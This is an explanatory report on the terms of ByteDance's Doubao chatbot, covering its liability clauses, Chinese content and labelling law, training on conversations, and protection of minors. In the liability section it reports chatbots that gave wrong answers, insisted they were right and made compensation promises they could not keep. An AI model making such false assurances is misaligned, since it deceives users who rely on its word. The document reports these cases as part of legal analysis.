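# ByteDance's terms for the Doubao chatbot: content rules, data use, labelling and minors

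## The documents and how to find the version in force

Doubao (豆包) is a chatbot that the Chinese technology company ByteDance offers in mainland China. People use it to look things up, write, make pictures, and talk by voice or video. ByteDance began internal tests in June 2023 and released the app that August. 凤凰网's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, cites figures from the research firm QuestMobile showing that Doubao had 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026, up 172.1% from a year earlier, and that they used it an average of 76.7 times each that month. Alibaba's Qianwen came second with 167.2 million users.

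ByteDance runs the service through Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology (北京春田知韵科技有限公司). The company was founded in July 2023, has registered capital of 1 million yuan and is wholly owned by Beijing Douyin Information Service, according to 钛媒体's *豆包关联公司申请注册“豆包云”商标*, a short item based on company records. Dissatisfied users who go to court sue Chuntian Zhiyun. It was the defendant in nine cases by mid-September 2026, according to 凤凰网's count from a company database.

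### What each document governs

Three documents set the terms. The user agreement (豆包用户协议) is the contract users accept by using Doubao. The usage rules (豆包使用规范) list what users may not do with it. The privacy policy covers what personal information the operator collects, why, and for how long. Evidence about their wording comes from press reports that cite single clauses and from an archive's summaries of past changes, not from full copies of the current Chinese texts.

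Under the user agreement, users who make judgements or act on the basis of the chatbot's output bear the consequences alone, 凤凰网 reported in September 2026 after looking up the text. A man from Jiaxing, in Zhejiang province, had asked Doubao when to bury his mother and followed its recommendation of 19 April 2026. A later answer described that date as inauspicious. He sued Chuntian Zhiyun for an apology and compensation, and argued before the Jiashan county court that the agreement consists of standard terms that place too much responsibility on the user. The company denied any infringement or fault. Another user sued in May after Doubao gave the fee for cancelling a flight as 5% and the actual charge was 40%, a loss of 600 yuan. Neither case had a reported outcome by 17 September, so it is unsettled how far the clause protects the operator.

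The agreement also covers some paid features. ByteDance launched a subscription tier, Doubao Professional, on 24 June 2026, at 68, 200 or 500 yuan a month, and kept everyday functions free. Within a week it had added terms to the user agreement for a second paid product, extra cloud storage. ITBear's *豆包服务再升级* (2026), a trade-press report of 30 June, cites two of the new clauses. Clause 4.2.1 gives ordinary accounts a free storage allowance and lets users buy more. Clause 4.2.3 names an affiliate, Beijing Feishu Technology, as the provider of the storage, data processing and technical support. Under the same passage, capacity, duration and price are those shown on the product page at the time of purchase.

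That last provision matters when working out what a customer bought, because the product page can change while the numbered clause stays the same. Doubao had earlier advertised its cloud drive as having almost unlimited capacity. By the end of June, ordinary accounts were limited to 5 terabytes, and a Doubao representative told the press that the unlimited offer had ended.

Much less is on record about how the three documents fit together. Neither 凤凰网 nor ITBear cites a clause that ranks them in case of conflict, sets out how the operator may amend them, or defines acceptance in detail. One cross-reference appears in ByteDance's July 2026 notice withdrawing custom agents, the chatbot characters that users had set up inside Doubao. As reported in 证券时报's *豆包智能体功能将于7月15日下线*, the notice left the handling of the agents' data after 15 October to the privacy policy.

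Chinese law limits what the operator can do with its clauses. Where a standard contract term allows two readings, the Civil Code requires the one less favourable to the party that drafted it. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that relies on consent must ask again when it changes the purpose or method of processing or the kinds of information it handles. These rules do not show what the clauses contain. Readers can look for the relevant passages in the Chinese text by searching for 不一致 or 冲突 (inconsistency, conflict), 修改 or 更新 (amendment, update) and 继续使用 (continued use). The last phrase usually signals a clause that treats staying on a service as agreement to its new terms.

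### The laws that shape the terms

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of internet content and generative AI. It issued most of the rules in the table, alone or jointly with other ministries. The national legislature passed the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the regulations on minors.

| Law or rule | In force from | Bearing on Doubao's terms |
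|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | 1 January 2021 | Voids standard terms that unreasonably reduce the drafter's liability or add to the other party's |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 1 November 2021 | Sets the legal grounds for processing personal information and requires a guardian's consent for children under 14 |
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | Give users a way to switch off personalised recommendations |
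| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | Regulate services that generate or alter text, images, sound and video |
| Generative AI Measures | 15 August 2023 | Require providers of public generative AI services to conclude a service agreement with registered users |
| Regulations on the protection of minors in cyberspace | 1 January 2024 | Set duties towards users under 18 across online services |
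| Labelling Measures | 1 September 2025 | Require marks on AI-generated content and an explanation of them in the user agreement |
| Humanlike AI Measures | 15 July 2026 | Regulate AI services that imitate human traits for sustained emotional interaction |

The Cyber Security Association of China (中国网络空间安全协会) also issued an industry standard on generative AI services for minors, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025 but does not have the force of these laws. Beijing Douyin Information Service, the parent of Doubao's operator, helped draft it. ByteDance therefore knew the standard well, but its role in the drafting does not show that Doubao's terms adopted any of the text.

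The table helps date a clause because a new rule gives a company a reason to revise its documents. It isn't enough by itself, because companies may revise early, late or for unrelated reasons, and a clause that matches a law may have been written years after it.

### Dating a clause: guardian consent

Chinese services commonly print an update date (更新日期) and an effective date (生效日期) at the top of their privacy policies. The update date is when the text was last changed, and the effective date is when the new text starts to apply, which may be later. Both dates refer to the whole document, so a policy that took effect in 2026 can still contain a sentence from 2023. A parent who wants to know when Doubao began requiring a guardian's consent for young children therefore has to compare older copies of its policy.

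Open Terms Archive, a public project that saves successive versions of online services' terms, holds such copies. Each version in its *Versions of terms from the GenAI collection* is a record of the terms at one point in time, without menus, advertisements or other legally irrelevant parts. Anyone can browse the versions, subscribe to notices of changes or download the whole set. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, started the collection for a research project, and volunteers later took it over. The collection spans 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025, according to its page, *Generative AI Contrib*. It covered 48 services in the European Union and China, and the software checked their terms twice a day.

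In *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age*, a memo on the privacy policy dated 4 March 2024, Hu (2024) reports that Doubao added a clause requiring minors under 14 to "obtain consent from their guardian" before using the service. The parent can open the stored copy from just before that date, check that the clause is missing, and open the next copy to read the Chinese wording. With two checks a day, comparing the copies can date the change on the public page to within about half a day, provided the tracking was working. The effective date printed in the new copy shows when the clause began to apply.

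In the same revision, Doubao also widened the data it collects to include "input information", which expressly covered dialogue content and search text, and added "etc." to the end of its list of behavioural data. Hu reads the "etc." as a further broadening, which is fair, since users can't tell from an open-ended list where collection stops. In the revised policy, Doubao also promised to make "every effort" to protect personal information and to keep it only for the period necessary to provide the service. That wording ties retention to the operator's needs and doesn't set a number of days.

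The March revision built on an earlier one, when Doubao introduced personalised recommendations of prompts and chatbots. To make these recommendations, it began collecting behavioural information such as clicks, searches, browsing and sharing, along with information from partners. Users could opt out. Open Terms Archive describes this earlier change in an undated memo, but Hu places it three months before March 2024, around December 2023. A reader who needs the exact day has to find it in the stored versions.

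The consent clause seems to have come late. The Personal Information Protection Law had required a guardian's consent for under-14s since November 2021, before Doubao existed, but the clause appeared only after the app had been public for about seven months. This does not prove a breach, because another document may have dealt with children's data in the meantime. The clause also differs from the law in substance. The law requires the company to obtain the guardian's consent to process a child's data, whereas the clause, in Hu's summary, requires the child to obtain consent to use the service. The company still has its legal duty, whatever the clause says.

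### September 2025 and July 2026

Stored copies from before and after 1 September 2025 are also worth comparing. The Labelling Measures took effect that day and call for the user agreement to explain labels, so ByteDance may well have revised its terms around then. The archive continued collecting copies for three months after that date. Both memos concern earlier changes and deal with data collection, so only the stored copies could show whether ByteDance revised its terms that autumn. The collection lists English as its language and used a server in London, so a reader should check that a stored copy is the Chinese text that binds users on the mainland.

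That route does not work for July 2026. The project's newer collection, described in Open Terms Archive's *genai eu*, began on 11 November 2025 and follows 12 services in the European Union only. Neither collection tracks Chinese terms after 1 December 2025, and the gap includes the start of both paid subscriptions and the Humanlike AI Measures. 罗 (2026), in *豆包千问智能体功能7月15日下线 AI拟人化互动新规同日施行*, pointed out that ByteDance's closing date for custom agents was the day those measures came into force. The timing is strong circumstantial evidence of a link, although ByteDance's notice gave only "product function adjustment" as the reason. It does not establish that the privacy policy changed on the same day.

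The latest dated evidence for the user agreement is the storage update of late June 2026 and the liability clause that 凤凰网 looked up in September. The last privacy policy change whose date and content are both known is from March 2024. Anyone who may later need to prove the wording should save the full text from the app, including its printed dates. A buyer should also save the product page and any separate membership agreement (会员服务协议) that appears at checkout, because press reports of the subscription launch gave prices and usage allowances but no contract terms.

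### Policies that belong to other products

A search in English for Doubao's privacy policy can lead to the wrong document. The research team behind Doubao's models has its own website. Doubao's *Privacy Policy* (2024), in effect from 20 May 2024, applies to that site and to other services that post or link to it, but the chatbot has a separate policy. The two are easy to confuse because the research site's policy also names Chuntian Zhiyun as the operator.

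Confusing the two policies would make the worked example wrong. The research site's policy defines children as people under 13 and generally bars them from the site, while the chatbot's policy of March 2024 admitted children under 14 with a guardian's consent. Under the research site's policy, changes take effect on posting or as otherwise indicated, and continued use counts as acceptance. The public record on the chatbot contains no such clause, so it would be a mistake to apply this one to Doubao's users.

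The terms for other ByteDance products need to be checked separately. Cici, the company's chatbot for users outside mainland China, is a separate service, as is the Doubao phone assistant, whose consumer version came out in September 2026. According to 华龙网's *豆包手机助手消费者版本发布* (2026), the phone assistant handles data on a principle of user control, and the first phone with the consumer version was due to go on sale on 16 September. That principle can't be assumed to apply to the chatbot's privacy policy.

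## Content bans, labelling duties and enforcement

The press reports and archive memos on Doubao's terms do not reproduce the list of bans in its usage rules. A user can still check a request against Article 4 of the Generative AI Measures, which applies to both users and providers of generative AI services. A request that breaks Article 4 is unlawful whether or not ByteDance's rules repeat the ban, but ByteDance may also forbid requests that the law allows.

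### The bans in Article 4

The Generative AI Measures require providers and users to uphold core socialist values, and forbid them to generate several kinds of content. These are the clauses on the state and its security:

| Wording in Article 4 | Translation |
|---|---|
| 煽动颠覆国家政权、推翻社会主义制度 | Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system |
| 危害国家安全和利益、损害国家形象 | Endangering national security and interests, or damaging the national image |
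| 煽动分裂国家、破坏国家统一和社会稳定 | Inciting secession, or undermining national unity and social stability |
| 宣扬恐怖主义、极端主义 | Promoting terrorism or extremism |

The same sentence bans the promotion of ethnic hatred and ethnic discrimination, violence, obscenity and pornography, and "false and harmful information". Other items in the article protect intellectual property, trade secrets, and other people's health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information. Two more apply mainly to the company, which must guard against discrimination when it designs algorithms and selects training data, and work to make output more accurate and the service more transparent.

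The verbs in the bans matter when judging a request. Asking Doubao why a separatist movement failed does not incite secession, but asking for a leaflet urging people to join the movement does. Content can fall under the ban on "damaging the national image" without inciting or promoting anything. On a broad reading, that ban could cover a satirical poem about an official or an invented picture of a polluted river, and the Measures do not define how much damage counts.

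The ban also applies to generating the content, so a text can break it even if the user never shows it to anyone. Publishing the text adds risks, such as a claim from someone whose reputation it harms. A refusal from Doubao is poor evidence that the user did anything wrong, since a company can set its filters to block more than the law forbids.

Without the usage rules, it is impossible to tell which of ByteDance's bans repeat Article 4 and which go beyond it. One known clause of the user agreement, which leaves users to bear the consequences of acting on output, has no counterpart in the Measures. Article 9 only requires an agreement that sets out both sides' rights and duties.

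The clause is common in the industry. The usage policy for Alibaba's Qianwen, also known as Qwen, took effect on 13 December 2025 and makes users responsible for the consequences in nearly the same terms. It is also more specific than Article 4. Under the policy, users should not paste in existing lyrics or literary works, and a request for a song in a named person's voice is listed as an example of a risky prompt. Users may not rely on output about a person for major decisions, such as those on credit, employment, housing or medical care, without human review. The policy also bans intimate images made without the subject's consent and content that encourages self-harm. These rules do not bind Doubao's users, and ByteDance may have set different limits.

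### How vague the categories are

In its official questions and answers on the Measures, the CAC justified the law by pointing to false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems and bias. It promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision that would vary with the type of service. Broad wording suits that aim because people can ask a chatbot almost anything, and a regulator that listed forbidden sentences could never keep the list complete. Some of the terms were also already in Chinese law. The Cybersecurity Law bans much of the same content, although it refers to the nation's "honour" rather than its "image", the word used in Article 4.

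Users are worse off because they can't predict which questions the chatbot will refuse. The operator has a reason to be cautious, because it must act against illegal content and report it, while the Measures contain no explicit rule against refusing a lawful question. A user who asks about a sensitive historical event may therefore get no answer, even though the question incites nothing.

Technical standards supply some of the detail. A 2024 standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names more than 30 safety risks and gives guidance on questions about China's political system and history. In tests, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The second sample has to include questions about China's political system, image and history, so the standard does not ban those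 subjects outright. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, which covers the later national standard, CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

The objection to vagueness is strongest for "national image" and weaker for terrorism, where people agree more on the clear cases. The standards reduce the vagueness for engineers who test a model, but they help a suspended user much less, because they set pass rates for a whole system and do not define when one person's request breaks the rules.

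### Explicit and implicit labels

Lawful content can still need a label under the Labelling Measures, which the CAC and three other government bodies issued on 7 March 2025. The measures require two kinds of label. An explicit label is text, sound or a graphic that users can clearly perceive, either in the content itself or in the interface around it. An implicit label is information that the provider writes into the file's data, where users won't readily notice it.

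Providers must add explicit labels for the services listed in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which include chatbots that write like a person, synthetic voices, and generated or altered faces. For text, the label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between, or the interface can carry a prominent notice. Audio needs a spoken notice or a recognisable rhythm. Video needs a notice on the opening frame and in a suitable place around the player. The implicit label goes in the file's metadata and records that the content is AI-generated, which provider made it, and its reference number.

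The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 took effect on the same day as the Labelling Measures and specifies how to make the labels. A text label must mention both AI and either generation or synthesis, so a company logo alone would not be enough. On a video, the text height must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side, and the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal speed.

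Three articles of the Labelling Measures bear directly on the contract and the user:

- Article 8 requires the provider to explain in its user agreement how it labels content and what the labels look like, and to prompt users to read and understand the labelling rules.
- Article 9 lets a provider supply content without an explicit label if a user asks for it. The user agreement must first make clear the user's own labelling duty and responsibility for the content, and the provider must keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.
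- Article 10 requires users who publish AI-generated content to declare it and to use the platform's labelling function. It forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so.

The exception in Article 9 covers only the visible mark. The information in the file stays, and a user who publishes the content must still declare it. Providers may offer output without the mark but don't have to. Press coverage of Doubao's terms does not show whether ByteDance offers it, or how the user agreement explains labels.

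The word "maliciously" makes it debatable whether the ban covers someone who accidentally cuts off the label while cropping a video to fit a phone screen. This is less debatable under the older Deep Synthesis Provisions, because Article 18 forbids using technical means to delete, alter or hide a label and does not mention malice.

### From Doubao to Douyin: one video

The textbook *一本学通AI绘画与视频生成* shows readers how to use Doubao to make a picture of a young woman jogging in a park in morning light. A user might turn that idea into a short video and post it on Douyin, ByteDance's video platform in mainland China.

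The prompt clearly complies with Article 4, since an invented jogger threatens neither the state nor anyone's rights. If the user uploads a photo of a neighbour and puts her face on the runner, the edit involves her rights over her likeness and personal information. An operator that offers face editing must prompt the user to inform her and obtain her separate consent. If the user falsely captions the clip as footage of a real missing woman, it could become false and harmful information even though the picture has not changed.

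Doubao's operator then has to label the video. Because it shows a generated human face, it needs an explicit label that viewers can see, as well as the one in the metadata. If the user downloads the file, the operator must make sure the copy includes the explicit label, so a notice shown only on Doubao's own screen would not be enough.

When the user uploads the clip, Douyin has separate duties. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English summary of the rules, lists verification, disclosure and preservation of labels among the tasks of platforms. In practice the outcome depends on what Douyin finds:

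| What the platform finds | Notice it adds |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The user must declare the video in all three cases. A user who relied on Douyin to detect it instead would break Article 10, even if the platform then added the right notice. The duty still applies if an editing program strips the file's metadata, and stripping it to hide the video's origin would break the ban on removing labels.

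Doubao and Douyin belong to the same group but have separate terms. Douyin can apply its own rules to reject or remove a clip that Doubao generated, whether or not the user's request broke Doubao's rules.

### Who answers for the output

Article 9 of the Generative AI Measures makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. This responsibility is owed to the authorities, which can warn the operator, order corrections and, in serious cases, order it to suspend the service. The liability clause in the user agreement covers the relationship between the operator and its customer. It can't transfer the operator's regulatory duties to the user, and Article 9 does not by itself entitle a user to compensation for a wrong answer.

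The lawsuit over the wrong flight-cancellation fee tests that second relationship. The user, whom 凤凰网 identifies only by the surname Li, had not checked the fee on the airline's website. When he complained to Doubao about his loss, the chatbot offered to help him recover the money. It promised to pay him the 600 yuan itself if he had not got it back by 6 May 2026, and generated a written "compensation commitment". When no money arrived by that date, Doubao said that, as an AI, it could not make transfers. Li sued Chuntian Zhiyun on 12 May, using a complaint he had asked Doubao to draft. No ruling had been reported by 17 September.

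The Hangzhou Internet Court had already dismissed a similar claim in December 2025. *豆包专业版最高500元包月 对于出现AI幻觉，豆包回复不负责* (顾, 2026) describes the judgment, the first in China on harm from an AI "hallucination", meaning false output that a model presents as fact. A user named Liang had asked another company's AI application about university admissions. The application gave inaccurate information, insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court classified generative AI as a service, not a product. It found that the company had warned of the system's limits in the interface and the user agreement, and that Liang had not proved any actual harm.

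Li has a stronger case than Liang on one of these points, because he can show a loss of 600 yuan. The chatbot's promise will probably not help him much, since Liang's claim failed despite a much larger promise. The outcome may depend on Doubao's risk warnings. 财富中文网's *字节的流量逻辑，为何在豆包这里失效了* (2026) reported on 7 June that Doubao had until recently answered medical and legal questions confidently with no disclaimer, but had begun adding risk warnings. According to the chatbot, these cover high-risk subjects such as investment, medicine, law and psychology, and its answers to everyday questions have not changed. A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of company policy, but if it is accurate, a question about a refund fee might still get no warning today.

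The operator can point to the liability clause in its user agreement, as the company in Hangzhou did, but such clauses have limits. The Civil Code requires a company to draw the other party's attention to standard terms that reduce its own liability. If it doesn't, the other party can argue that the term never became part of the contract. A clause also cannot exclude liability for property damage that the company causes deliberately or through gross negligence. The man who sued over his mother's burial date argued in court that the general warnings were inadequate and that the operator had not vetted its sources. A lawyer cited by 凤凰网 thought the man would have some difficulty winning.

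He Yuan, a partner at a law firm in Hangzhou, told 顾 that the operator's duty of care stays largely the same when users pay for Doubao, because a subscription buys more answers faster but does not guarantee that they are correct. He gave that opinion within two days of the launch of Doubao Professional. A court could take a different view if the company had advertised a paid function as reliable for a particular task.

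### Blocking, suspension and human review

When the operator finds illegal content, Article 14 of the Generative AI Measures requires it to stop generating or transmitting the content, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. When it finds a user engaging in illegal activity, it must act against the user by issuing a warning, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the matter.

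The article requires the operator to take these steps against users "in accordance with law and contract", and the usage rules form part of that contract. ByteDance can use them to forbid legal conduct and set a penalty for it. The duty to report under Article 14 covers illegal activity, not every breach of contract, so a user who breaks a purely contractual rule may lose an account without that article requiring the operator to inform the authorities.

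The operator has to check what users type and upload to find violations. Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to review users' input and the results "by technical or manual means". This allows employees to read conversations, so users have no good reason to assume that only software will see their chats. Article 10 does not specify how often employees look or whether they see only what software has flagged.

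In June 2026, people online began to argue about whether staff could read their everyday Doubao chats, after the chatbot reportedly banned a user who had sent it private photos, according to 新浪乐迷公社's *字节跳动开发AI豆包 后台审核人员有多少？* (2026). The article also describes a review system in which software screens content and people then check high-risk cases. It carries a notice that AI wrote it, and no report from an established outlet backs up its claims about the ban or the review system.

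Even if the ban happened as described, it is unclear which rule the user broke. Article 4 forbids generating obscene content, but sending a photo to a chatbot does not generate content. A photo of someone else could violate that person's privacy. If the photo showed the user's own body, the operator would probably have to rely on its usage rules, and the outcome would depend on their exact wording and on whether the ban was proportionate.

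Users who believe the operator has made a mistake can appeal or complain. Article 12 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to offer users a convenient way to appeal, publish the procedure and the time limit for a response, and report the result. The Generative AI Measures add a similar duty for complaints from the public and give users the right to complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules. Neither set of rules specifies how many days a provider has to respond or requires an independent reviewer, so much depends on the company's published procedure.

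Complaints made through this channel may go unanswered. 凤凰网 reported that the plaintiff in the burial case complained to Doubao's operator before he sued and got no reply. His complaint was about bad advice, not a ban, but a banned user could also get no reply. Anyone preparing an appeal should save the suspension notice and the conversation that led to it, since they may lose access to the account before the dispute is resolved.

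## Use of conversations as data and protection of minors

ByteDance uses people's conversations with Doubao to improve its models unless they switch this off. 唐静怡 (2026) found this default in late May 2026 while testing several Chinese chatbots for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (*你发给AI看手相的图，都默认投喂模型了吗？*). The most recent account of the privacy policy itself is a research comparison from January 2026, so some of the steps below are based only on the law.

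### One conversation, from upload to deletion

Doubao's policy has covered dialogue content since March 2024. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), which compares the policies of seven chatbots and companion apps, lists more kinds of data for Doubao, including medical test results, facial recognition data, screen recordings and the location stored in an image file. A user who photographs a blood test and asks Doubao what the figures mean could therefore give ByteDance both the results and the place where they took the photo.

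Article 11 of the Generative AI Measures forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information. When a user sends Doubao a photo of a blood test to explain, collecting the results is easy to justify because Doubao needs them to answer. Collecting the location stored in the photo is harder to justify because the answer doesn't depend on it. A screenshot of the photo usually omits the location.

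Health data is also "sensitive" under the Personal Information Protection Law. A company may process it only for a specific purpose, with a real need, and with separate consent, meaning consent to that particular use. Southern Metropolis Daily had earlier found that several leading chatbots poorly explained how they handle images and voice recordings containing biometric data, and did not obtain separate consent. 唐 does not say whether Doubao was one of them.

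**Training.** Users can keep their conversations out of training by opening 设置 (settings), then 隐私与权限 (privacy and permissions), and turning off 帮助模型改进效果 ("help improve the model"). In a Q&A about this setting, ByteDance promises to link the data only to a random ID and not to the user's identity, not to use it for other purposes without consent, and not to provide it to third parties.

Chinese law distinguishes de-identified data, which someone with additional information could link to a person, from anonymised data, which nobody can link to a person. Only anonymised data falls outside the Personal Information Protection Law. Replacing the account name with a random ID does not anonymise a photo that shows a patient's name.

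It is debatable whether a switch that is on by default amounts to consent. Article 7 of the Generative AI Measures requires consent or another lawful basis for training on personal information, and the Personal Information Protection Law requires consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit. ByteDance could argue that users consent when they accept the privacy policy. Liu Jinrui, a researcher at the China Law Society whom 唐 cites, questions training on prompts by default and only offering an opt-out. His objection is especially strong for the blood test, since accepting a general policy is hard to describe as separate consent to training on health data.

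Doubao still makes it easier to refuse training than some competitors do. 唐 found no way to refuse in Baidu's Wenxin or in Kimi, while users of Alibaba's Qianwen had to contact the company. Tencent's Yuanbao had its service improvement programme off by default. Chinese guidance recommends that users be able to refuse training in no more than four taps from the main screen. Doubao meets that limit if its settings menu is one tap away.

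Doubao's March 2024 promise to keep personal information only as long as necessary does not specify a period, although the Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to tell users how long it will keep their data. Article 11 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services forbids providers to unlawfully keep inputs that can identify a user, but it sets no time limit. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, so some technical records may remain after a user deletes a chat.

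The accounts of Doubao's policy do not establish where ByteDance stores conversations. By law, companies that handle personal information above a volume set by the CAC must store it in mainland China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Doubao has more than 380 million monthly users, so it very likely exceeds that volume.

ByteDance's promise about third parties covers data used for model improvement. If a user saves a blood test to Doubao's cloud drive, ByteDance's affiliate Beijing Feishu Technology also processes it. The law allows a company to entrust processing to another firm that follows its instructions. If Feishu used the file for its own purposes, Doubao's operator would have to name Feishu to the user, explain the purpose and obtain separate consent.

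Article 11 requires the provider to promptly handle requests to see, copy, correct or delete personal information. The Personal Information Protection Law also requires deletion when the user withdraws consent or the provider no longer needs the data. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* records no export function in Doubao's policy, but users can still ask the provider for a copy because the law gives them that right.

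Deleting a chat does not necessarily remove its effect on a model. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and 唐 notes that researchers extracted hundreds of real names, telephone numbers and email addresses from ChatGPT in 2024. Where deletion is technically difficult, Chinese law lets a company keep the data but requires it to stop all processing other than storage and protection. How that rule applies to a trained model is unsettled. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier, lawful training unlawful. A user who objects to training is therefore better off changing the setting before uploading a photo.

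### Refusing recommendations and refusing training

The earlier opt-out that Open Terms Archive recorded covers personalised recommendations. The training setting governs whether the company uses conversations to improve its models.

Turning off recommendations does not necessarily turn off training, or vice versa. Someone who refuses recommendations may stop seeing prompts about blood pressure after the blood test, while the conversation remains available for training. Someone who refuses only training may still get suggestions based on what they click.

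The legal grounds also differ. The algorithmic recommendation provisions require a convenient way to switch off personalised recommendations, whatever the company's legal basis for collecting the data. A user who refuses training is withholding or withdrawing consent, and the company can't deny service for that reason unless it needs the data to provide the service. A chatbot can answer a question without being trained on it, so ByteDance would struggle to justify making Doubao conditional on training. In its privacy policy for Yuanbao, Tencent expressly promises that refusal won't affect use of the product.

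### Two users, aged 13 and 16

Chinese law treats everyone under 18 as a minor, but who controls a minor's data changes when they turn 14. The table applies the main rules to two Doubao users.

| Question | Aged 13 | Aged 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents to the use of personal information? | A parent or other guardian | The user |
| Is all of the user's personal information sensitive? | Yes | No, only certain kinds, such as health data |
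| Does Doubao's March 2024 clause require a guardian's consent? | Yes | No |
| Do the 2024 regulations on minors online apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the user buy a subscription alone? | Only if the purchase suits the child's age and understanding | The same, unless the user lives mainly on their own earnings |

For the 13-year-old, the company must have special rules for handling children's data. Provisions on children's personal information, in force since October 2019, also require it to tell the guardian where it will store the data, for how long, and what will happen to the data afterwards. A notice that only promised to keep data for the "necessary" period would not be enough. Doubao may have a separate children's policy that goes further, which a parent can look for under the name 儿童个人信息保护规则.

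The March 2024 clause depends on the child's honesty. Hu's summary includes no step in which the operator contacts the guardian or checks the child's age. A 13-year-old who ignores the clause could use Doubao like an adult, and the operator could train on the conversations without the guardian's agreement.

Real-name checks close only part of this gap. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers to verify users' identity, for example through a mobile number, before letting them publish content. Chinese mobile numbers are registered to a named person, but a child's number is often registered to a parent. Checking an identity card or a face would be more reliable, but would require collecting more sensitive data from every user.

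Article 10 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to state who their service is for and to take effective steps against minors' overreliance or addiction. It sets no minimum age, daily limit or method of checking. The 2024 regulations are more specific, requiring games, livestreaming, audio and video, social networks and similar services to offer a minors' mode with controls over time, functions and content, and to limit how much minors spend. Chatbots are not listed, but the words "and similar" could cover them. Platforms with very large numbers of young users, or a marked influence on them, must also provide a minors' mode or a dedicated section, among other duties.

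The press coverage and archive memos do not describe a minors' mode, a time limit or a spending cap in Doubao. A parent can check the app's settings for 未成年人模式 (minors' mode) or 青少年模式 (youth mode), or use the phone's own minors' mode. Separately from Doubao's terms, the CAC proposed in August 2023 default phone limits of one hour a day for children aged 8 to 15 and two hours for those aged 16 and 17.

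The age problem affects parents when a child spends money. If the 13-year-old buys the 500-yuan monthly plan, a parent can refuse to approve the contract and ask for the money back. A parent may be able to do the same if the 16-year-old buys the 68-yuan plan, although a court could more easily find that this plan suits someone of that age. In both cases the parent may have to prove that the child made the purchase, which is difficult if the account and payment method are in the parent's name.

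*从限制到调控* (刘晓春, 2025) finds a wider weakness in minors' modes. They rely on identifying the user, setting permissions and giving parents controls, all of which require information that companies and parents often lack. 刘, a law professor, proposes using AI to recognise young users and adapt protection to them. That could detect a 13-year-old using a parent's account, but the system would have to analyse conversations, including those of adults, for signs of age.

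### The Humanlike AI Measures

The CAC and four other departments issued the Humanlike AI Measures on 10 April 2026. According to a Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples. The measures do not cover services without continuing emotional interaction.

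A single question about a blood test is therefore outside their scope, even if Doubao answers in a warm voice. A custom agent that played a user's boyfriend every evening would very probably have been within it, but one that only corrected English grammar would not. The case of a lonely user who confides in the standard Doubao assistant every night is harder, because ByteDance offers the assistant as a general tool but the definition depends on the interaction that the service provides.

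The measures set content rules, require safety assessments and steps against addiction, and give minors and older people stronger protection. Providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026).

The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering minors emotional companionship. Guardians could have received risk alerts, seen a summary of the child's use, blocked particular characters, limited time and prevented payments. A provider that suspected a user was a minor would have had to switch the account to a minors' mode and offer a way to appeal. The draft would also have barred providers from training on users' interactions without separate consent, a stricter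 rule than Doubao's default. Regulators can change a draft before adopting it, so parents and lawyers can rely only on duties that appear in the final text.

Supporters of the rules point out that a companion app can harm a user without producing illegal content. Filters for banned content would miss a character that persuades a teenager to stay up talking until three in the morning. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence and information security among the growing risks. 段志超, 王雨婷, 洪丹敏 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, describe the measures as the first to treat the appeal of a humanlike character as the central risk.

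Critics accept much of that case but object to the measures' definitions and categories. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) argue that the measures need clearer definitions of key concepts, leave the position of regulated companies unclear, and use too narrow a test for vulnerable users. They would combine a general definition with a list of examples, separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, and take users' mental state into account. Considering mental state would help a depressed 30-year-old, whom age-based protections do not cover. It would also give companies a reason to assess users' mental health from their conversations, and those assessments would be sensitive information.

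### The end of custom agents

ByteDance announced on 3 July 2026 that it would withdraw custom agents from Doubao on 15 July. Users could give each agent an identity, a tone and a field of expertise, and each agent kept its own memory of past conversations. In its notice, ByteDance advised users to save important content as screenshots or exported text (cited in IT之家, *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份*, 2026).

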